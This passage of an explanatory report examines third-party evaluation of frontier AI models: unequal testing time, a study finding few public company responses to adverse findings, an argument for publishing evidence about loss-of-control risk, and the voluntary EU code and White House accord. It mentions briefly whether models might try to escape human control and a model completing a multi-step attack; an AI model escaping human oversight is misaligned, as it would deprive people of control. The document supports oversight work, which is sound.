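Unequal access can also make a comparison unfair, even if the evaluator is impartial. SecureBio had agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test Astra but received four, and it reduced the scope of its work. The AEF-1 standard says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. If another developer allowed 20 days, its model might look more dangerous because SecureBio had longer to bring out its abilities. An evaluator that wants others to accept its comparisons needs to keep time and access constant, or at least report them, as SecureBio did.

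Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that evaluators accept such terms because companies have all the bargaining power. He wants the law to require third-party evaluations and to specify how extensive they must be.

### Do outside findings change what companies do?

An accepted result achieves little if nobody acts on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) looked for public evidence that anyone had acted on evaluation findings. Its researchers collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard.

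Of the 211 findings, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), the researchers found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 in some documented way, but only one case involved binding action.

Under the study's definition, a company responded to a finding only if it described a specific measure, such as a change to the model or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. A company that quietly fixed a weakness after an evaluator's email would count as not responding. The 86% is therefore an upper limit on how often companies ignored findings, and the true share could be much lower.

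It is a better measure of how often outsiders can see that a company acted. This matters for reuse because a customer or competitor reading an adverse finding needs to know whether it still applies to the current model. If the developer has fixed the problem without saying so, the old finding is misleading, and someone has to retest the model to find out.

The Belfer researchers compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies in fields such as food, drugs and transport. They recommend formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. A simple version would require a developer to answer each serious finding publicly within a set period, stating what it changed and which checkpoint contains the change.

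### Is there anything to audit yet?

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, thinks much of the discussion about auditors starts too late in the process. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. No company makes public claims that cover all the important questions, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. She therefore thinks outsiders should concentrate on producing evidence by forming hypotheses and finding creative ways to test them.

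Cotra also wants investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, for three reasons. Competitors could learn from it, which matters because legal and social obstacles make detailed private exchanges difficult. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from fast development, could help set standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, so it would be harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. She admits that METR didn't fully meet this ideal, since its report on the Hugging Face attack described its methods but didn't include its prompts or code.

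Her argument is strongest for the risk she discusses. Capability results are often more precise. For example, a second team with the same network and checkpoint could check the claim that "Mythos Preview finished this 32-step attack in 3 of 10 runs." A claim that a model doesn't meaningfully help novices make a known weapon is much harder to audit, unless the developer has said beforehand which results would prove it wrong. STREAM asks developers to do this, so better reporting could make some vague claims testable.

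Auditors can be useful before the science is settled, because their questions can force a company to clarify its claims. But certifying a vague claim as "verified" would give it more authority without adding evidence for it. For now, shared evaluators are much better placed to certify measurements than conclusions about safety. Similarly, the OECD's system for chemicals commits governments to accept each other's data but lets each government make its own decisions.

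### What the EU code and the White House accord ask for

Neither the EU's code of practice nor the White House accord establishes mutual acceptance of evaluation results. Developers that sign the code must test their own models even when it also requires an external evaluation, so an outside result doesn't replace the developer's own testing. Signing the code is voluntary, which is probably why NPR describes third-party evaluation in the EU as a recommendation.

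The accord that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed at the White House in September 2026 is also voluntary. The companies pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. An audit of practices might establish that a company tests every model for cyber capability before release without checking any of the scores. Each company could also use a different auditor with different methods. Competitors could rely on the results more easily if the auditors also ran some common tests and published how closely their results agreed.
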